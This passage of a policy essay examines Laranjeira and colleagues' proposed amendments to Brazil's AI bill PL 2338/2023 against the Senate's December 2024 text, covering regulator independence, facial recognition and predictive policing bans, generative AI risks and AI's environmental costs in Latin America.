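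### An independent regulator

All of this depends on a capable regulator. Article 32 of the filed bill let the federal executive choose the authority and did not guarantee the authority's independence. Azevedo and colleagues object to this because the authority would have to supervise public bodies as well as companies. A regulator whose budget and directors depended on a minister might hesitate to investigate that minister's welfare or policing systems.

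They ask for an autonomous public agency with control over its own decisions, staff and budget. The government could not remove its directors at will, and companies could not appeal to a minister against its decisions. It would hold public consultations before making important rules and set procedures for reporting serious incidents.

They would accept the ANPD instead of a new body if it received wider powers, more money and more staff with the right expertise. The dissertation's staffing figures help to explain this condition. Congress had made the ANPD a legally separate agency in 2022, so by the time of the 2023 proposals its resources were a bigger problem than its legal form. Picolo, the first of the three authors, testified in the Senate on 26 October 2023, while Eduardo Gomes was still revising the bill.

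### The case against Lapin's proposals

Audits and impact assessments are hardest for small companies to afford, so cost is again a fair objection. Article 32 of the filed bill allowed the regulator to set easier conditions for small businesses and start-ups, and Azevedo and colleagues kept that provision. The provision helps, though companies cannot know in advance how much easier the conditions will be. The regulator should not ease them too far, because, as Laranjeira de Pereira notes, a small company with a lot of personal data can still do great harm.

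The objection about secrecy is partly right, because competitors could copy a valuable model and fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection. Laranjeira de Pereira replies to the concern about fraud that companies have not explained why society should rely on systems that are so easy to game. This dismisses the concern too quickly, since even a good fraud detection system works better when criminals do not know what it looks for. Confidential audits are a better answer than public disclosure in such cases, and Lapin's draft allows for them.

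Overlapping regulators are the hardest problem. In the dissertation's example, a hospital may answer to the ANPD for its data and to a health agency for its services. The two may have different priorities, and one could punish a company that satisfies the other. The filed bill required the AI authority to coordinate with sector regulators, and Lapin's amendments add no rule for resolving disagreements. A sector regulator should probably lead on technical standards in its field, while the central authority protects the rights that apply in every sector.

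### What the Senate approved and what has followed

The Senate's December 2024 text makes the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation and governance, in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields. Lapin was willing to accept a similar arrangement, provided that the ANPD gets the resources. The text also replaces suppliers and operators with developers, distributors and deployers, which is nearly the division that Azevedo and colleagues proposed, though the senators may not have taken it from them.

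Lapin fared worse on individual rights. Azevedo and colleagues had praised the filed bill because its rights covered every AI system. The Senate kept a general right to know when one is dealing with AI, but it applied the rights to an explanation, to challenge a decision and to human review only to high-risk systems. It also made the preliminary risk assessment largely voluntary. Together these changes give companies a reason to treat a borderline system as low-risk, and the people it affects would have less information to support an objection.

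The regulator's legal basis was still unsettled. Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president can propose laws on the structure of federal executive bodies, so companies could challenge the duties that PL 2338/2023, a senator's bill, gives to the ANPD. The federal government made the ANPD a full regulatory agency in September 2025. Late that year it also sent Congress PL 6237/2025, its own bill on the national system and the ANPD's role in it, which would remove the grounds for such a challenge. These steps bring the regulator closer to the one Lapin asked for, but PL 2338/2023 is still in the Chamber, and without it the ANPD can act against AI systems mainly where they process personal data.

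## Which harms the law should address first

In their 2023 technical note, Azevedo and colleagues propose banning only those uses of AI whose harm to fundamental rights is hard to avoid, reduce or compensate for. No audit by a company or public body, however careful, would exempt these uses. They name five: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, emotion recognition, lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality. They also want the regulator to be able to add to the list.

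### The proposed bans

The table compares their proposals with the bill as filed and with the text the Senate passed in December 2024. The internet steering committee CGI.br quotes most of the Senate's bans in a March 2026 technical note. The entries on weapons and emotion recognition rely on the list of prohibited uses in the law firm Campos Thomaz's *Infographic Brazilian AI Bill of Law* (2025).

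| Use | Bill as filed | 2023 technical note | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public spaces | Legal with a specific federal law and a court order | Ban | Ban with four exceptions |
| Biometric identification by police from recordings | High-risk | Ban | Outside the ban, which covers only live systems |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | High-risk | Ban | Ban, but a similar use is still on the high-risk list |
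| Emotion recognition | Legal if people receive notice | Ban | Not on the list of bans |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No specific ban | Ban | Ban |
| Social scoring by public authorities | Ban if "illegitimate or disproportionate" | Ban | Ban if "illegitimate or disproportionate" |

CGI.br wants to delete the last condition, because it thinks a universal score for access to public services can never be proportionate.

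Azevedo and colleagues object to emotion recognition because it invades privacy and because nobody can reliably identify emotions from facial expressions alone. They would delete the bill's duty to notify people, since it implies that the practice is legal. But their wording would ban any system that recognises emotions, with no exception for medicine or research.

Their case against predictive policing is stronger. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happened. A system trained on these records can send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they will record more crime. The three authors add that courts should punish people for what they have done, not for their personality. CGI.br agrees that predicting a person's crimes conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and thinks no technical improvement can fix this.

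Azevedo and colleagues would also ban the "analytical study" of crimes involving individuals, which the filed bill described as searching large datasets for unknown patterns. The ban could stop police from linking a series of burglaries or tracing a fraud. CGI.br accepts that such analysis can help investigators, and its narrower position is better.

The Senate adopted the main part of this proposal by banning systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict offences. But article 14 still lists systems that administrative authorities use to profile individuals and predict offences as high-risk. CGI.br asks the Chamber to remove this contradiction. The 2023 commentary had not objected to the same item in the filed bill. The ban covers predictions about people and groups, but apparently not forecasts of where and when crime will occur.

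### Facial recognition in policing

Azevedo and colleagues argue that putting police uses on the high-risk list amounts to approving them. They are right that police could then use such systems as long as they met the extra duties. But these systems are already in use without the bill. CGI.br cites the monitoring project O Panóptico, which counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security in December 2025 that together could be used to watch about 87 million people. The LGPD does not apply to public security, which it leaves to a separate law that Brazil still lacks. Taking police uses off the high-risk list therefore helps only if the law also bans them, as Lapin's draft would.

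Article 15 of the filed bill allowed continuous biometric identification in public spaces if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it. It covered serious crimes, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. Azevedo and colleagues call the provision on crimes in progress unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a court order.

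This objection is weaker than it seems, because Article 15 regulated the cameras and did not change the rules on arrest. An officer who saw a robbery could still have stopped the robber. The real problem was that, in practice, a judge can hardly authorise a search for a crime that has not happened yet.

Supporters of regulated facial recognition argue that police already look for people named in arrest warrants, but no officer can remember thousands of faces. A camera might find a fugitive or a missing child whom officers would miss in a crowd. Supporters add that an alert only gives officers a reason to check someone's identity, and that trained staff would supervise the system and be accountable for mistakes. Azevedo and colleagues reply that supervision cannot make up for the technology's capacity to discriminate on a massive scale.

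They cite evidence of error from Wales, where police tested facial recognition at more than a dozen public events. In one test, more than 90% of the nearly 2,500 alerts were for innocent people. That test took place in 2018 or earlier, and newer systems are more accurate. The share of false alerts is also a poor measure of accuracy, because almost everyone who walks past a camera is innocent.

Suppose cameras scan a million people in a day, 20 of whom are wanted. The system finds 18 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. It still produces about 100 false alerts, so roughly 85% of its alerts are wrong. Supporters can point to the more than 999,000 people the system correctly ignored, and opponents to the 100 innocent people police stopped to find 18 suspects. Better software reduces false alerts, but a city that scans enough people will always have some.

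The evidence on race is also less direct than the 2023 technical note implies. The note cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial systems did worse on Black people and women. But that study tested whether software could tell a person's gender from a photograph, not whether it could match a face to a wanted list.

*The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* reports that 90% of the people whom Brazilian police arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. In 2021 about 56% of Brazilians described themselves as Black or mixed-race, two groups that Brazilian statistics usually combine. Biased software could explain part of the gap, but so could the location of the cameras and the names on the wanted lists, which more accurate software would not change.

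A 2025 national survey by the research centre CESeC and the federal public defender's office provides more recent evidence. According to CGI.br's summary, the survey found low hit rates, little transparency or supervision, serious cases in which police detained innocent people, and little evidence that the technology achieves its aims. These findings weaken the supporters' case, which depends on the cameras catching enough fugitives to justify the wrongful stops.

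Police can also use a system for more than its original purpose. Buenos Aires introduced facial recognition to find about 40,000 fugitives, and officials used it to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

The Senate's text bans live biometric identification in public spaces but allows it for:

- criminal investigations, with a prior court order, if there are reasonable signs of guilt, no other way to get the evidence and the offence is not minor;
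- searches for victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or safety;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, if police inform a judge immediately;
- recapturing escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants and other court orders.

The third exception drops the requirement for a prior court order. This meets Lapin's constitutional objection, but it is not the change Lapin wanted. The fourth is probably the widest, because there are always outstanding warrants. CGI.br points out that police cannot switch on a camera for a single case. To catch a crime in progress or find a missing person, the system must already be scanning everyone who passes. The exceptions therefore limit what police may look for, but not how many people they scan. CGI.br also warns that the text does not explicitly list these uses as high-risk, so the bill's main duties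 might not apply to them.

CGI.br would delete all four exceptions and let regulators create new ones after public consultation, under a specific law with judicial control and human review. This is less absolute than Lapin's ban and more practical, because it could allow a search for a kidnapped child without approving permanent surveillance in advance. The Chamber's rapporteur does not appear to have published an alternative.

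### Generative AI and extinction risk

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or sound. Azevedo and colleagues think two popular stories distract from the harm these systems already do. One is that they make everyone more productive. The other, which some developers tell themselves, is that technological progress leads to human extinction. The three authors call the second story sensationalism.

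They instead list ten present harms, including disinformation, racist and sexist output, data leaks, help writing cyberattack tools, and the unpaid use of traditional peoples' knowledge. They also fear that models trained mainly on data from rich countries will push aside other ways of understanding the world, so they propose adding the protection of Brazil's cultural and artistic diversity to the bill's principles. *Generative artificial intelligence and the risk of technodigital colonialism*, a 2025 article from the University of Brasília, raises similar concerns about knowledge production.

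Their main proposals on generative AI are:

- Regulators and research centres would get access to training data, so that they could look for discrimination and for unpaid use of protected works or traditional knowledge.
- Congress would consider making developers put watermarks in generated content. The authors admit that people can evade watermarks.
- Developers would publish reports on the people who label data and moderate content for them. The reports would cover the number of workers, their tasks, conditions, pay and demographic profile, and any intermediary company.

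The proposed labour reports respond to a June 2023 investigation by Intercept Brasil into Brazilians who earned fractions of a cent for such tasks. Azevedo and colleagues doubt that an AI law should regulate the work itself, but disclosure would at least give Congress facts for a separate law on platform work. Unlike most of their amendments, these proposals have no draft wording.

The dismissal of extinction risk is the weakest part of their chapter. They do not discuss what more capable models could do. Their only source for the claim that developers are sensationalist is a news story whose headline is about AI replacing up to 80% of jobs. Yet in May 2023, three months before they published, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

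The case for including severe risks in the law holds even if they may never happen. A list of high-risk uses works well for hiring or credit, where the danger depends on what a company does with a system. But a model able to plan a major cyberattack is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Compensation is little help after a catastrophe, so the law has to require testing and safeguards beforehand. Most of the strongest models come from abroad, and Brazil could make such tests a condition of offering them in the country.

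Cyberattacks show that the line between present and future harms is not very clear. Azevedo and colleagues listed them as a present harm in 2023, and models have become far more capable since. Rangel (2026), in *Livro alerta sobre o perigo por trás da Inteligência Artificial*, reports that Professor Giancarlo Guizzardi names cyberattacks and falsified data as the main risks of AI in his new book. Concern about severe harm therefore need not distract from real problems, though this does not prove that AI could cause extinction. A law can require both labour reports and safety tests, and the same regulator could enforce them.

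Laranjeira does not seem to have changed his view. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Underscored by the algorithm* (2022), he and Thiago Moraes wrote that experts regarded claims that superintelligent machines were approaching as "absurd", and that such stories hid AI's environmental damage. By 2023 this was a poor description of expert opinion. His 2024 articles for the foundation focus on the environment and do not return to extinction risk, although he complains about hype in one of them.

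The Senate's text addresses some present harms. According to CGI.br, generative and general-purpose systems are subject to more duties than ordinary low-risk ones, and a copyright section covers the use of protected works. The duty to label synthetic content is narrower than Lapin's watermark proposal because it applies only to high-risk systems. Article 77 leaves online content moderation to a separate law, which limits what the bill can do about disinformation.

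The Senate also banned systems whose purpose is to enable child sexual abuse material. CGI.br doubts that a ban based on purpose is enough. In January 2026 the consumer group Idec asked the government to suspend Grok, the AI assistant of Elon Musk's xAI, over violations of the rights of women and children. Users had created sexual images of people without their consent. xAI presumably did not design Grok for this purpose, so the ban might not apply. CGI.br proposes letting a regulator ban a system whose developer repeatedly fails to prevent such uses. It would also extend the ban to sexual images of anyone who has not consented.

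### Work, minerals and water in Latin America

Laranjeira has written more about AI's material costs than about any of the proposed bans. In the 2022 essay, he and Moraes described people who label images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform for about two US dollars an hour, without a minimum wage or social benefits. They also traced the industry's demand for lithium and for metals from conflict zones. They thought the wording on labour rights and environmental protection in PL 21/2020 was too general to help.

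He extended the argument on his own in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The sustainability of AI beyond regulation* (2024). He writes that governments like to promote AI that helps the environment but pay less attention to the environmental harm AI causes. Neither Brazil's nor Chile's national AI strategy listed heavy resource use among AI's risks. Yet the global digital industry has used gold and cassiterite, a tin ore, from Indigenous lands in Brazil, and lithium and water from Chile.

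He suggests building data centres where water is plentiful, making hardware last longer and supporting communities' own uses of AI. Some Indigenous leaders, for example, have asked for money to buy drones to patrol their land against illegal miners. He warns that renewable energy is not a complete solution, because dams damage ecosystems and wind farms have affected access to water for Quilombola communities, who descend from people who escaped slavery. He admits that these measures would only reduce the problem, which he sees as rooted in capitalism and colonialism.

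The 2023 technical note mainly proposes disclosure. Its draft would require companies to report the energy, water and other resources their systems use, from design and training to the underlying infrastructure, and what they do to reduce that use. Azevedo and colleagues base the proposal partly on the Escazú Agreement, a regional treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and justice. Brazil signed the treaty in 2018, and the president sent it to Congress for ratification in May 2023, but it was not yet binding on Brazil.

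Laranjeira and Lapin write that training a large AI model emits almost five times as much carbon dioxide as an average car does over its lifetime, but this figure needs correction. It comes from researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose estimate included an automated search through many possible designs. Laranjeira and Moraes were more careful in 2022, when they referred to "training and developing" a model. Google researchers calculated in 2021 that the estimate was about 88 times too high for the search as Google had run it. Today's largest models need far more computing power, so the correction does not mean that AI's footprint is small. The Massachusetts researchers had to guess because they lacked Google's data, which is a good argument for disclosure.

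The second figure is for a Google data centre in Uruguay, which they expected to use up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, enough drinking water for 55,000 people. This was the maximum under an early plan, and Google later switched to air cooling. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, Laranjeira gives the same figure for a different Google project, in Cerrillos, Chile. The two plans may have been similar, or he may have confused them. His account of the dispute in Chile is more useful than the figure. Residents had to go to court to learn more about the project, and a later ruling suspended construction.

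In the same article he criticises the EU's final AI Act because it requires energy figures only for general-purpose models and ignores water, minerals and electronic waste. Research has a similar bias. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies and found that 72% of the environmental ones focused narrowly on energy use and carbon emissions, while only 11% considered systemic effects.

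Lapin's draft has the opposite problem, because it applies to every company that develops, supplies or uses AI. A small business that rents a model from a foreign company cannot measure the water used to cool the servers that run it. Laranjeira himself wrote in 2024 that it makes more sense to assess the digital industry as a whole than to map the consumption of every application. Reports from data centres and large developers would give the public most of the useful information at a much lower cost.

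Disclosure also does little about Latin America's dependence on foreign companies. Kalil, in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, describes a form of "regulatory dumping", in which companies invest in safety and compliance where rules are strict and leave poorer countries with weaker protection. She adds that Brazil now matters to the AI industry for its energy, water and land. This gives the country some bargaining power, but the government also wants the investment. A May 2025 news story listed in the University of Bonn CV covers the finance minister's efforts to attract American technology companies to build data centres. Local data centres could make Brazil less dependent on computing abroad, but not if foreign companies own them and Brazil gets few of the benefits.

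Laranjeira's recent work has focused on this question. In a December 2024 article in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, he and Picolo discussed whether data centres could be sustainable. The Senate did not adopt the general duty of environmental disclosure they proposed. According to CGI.br, only a few basic duties apply to a system that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose.
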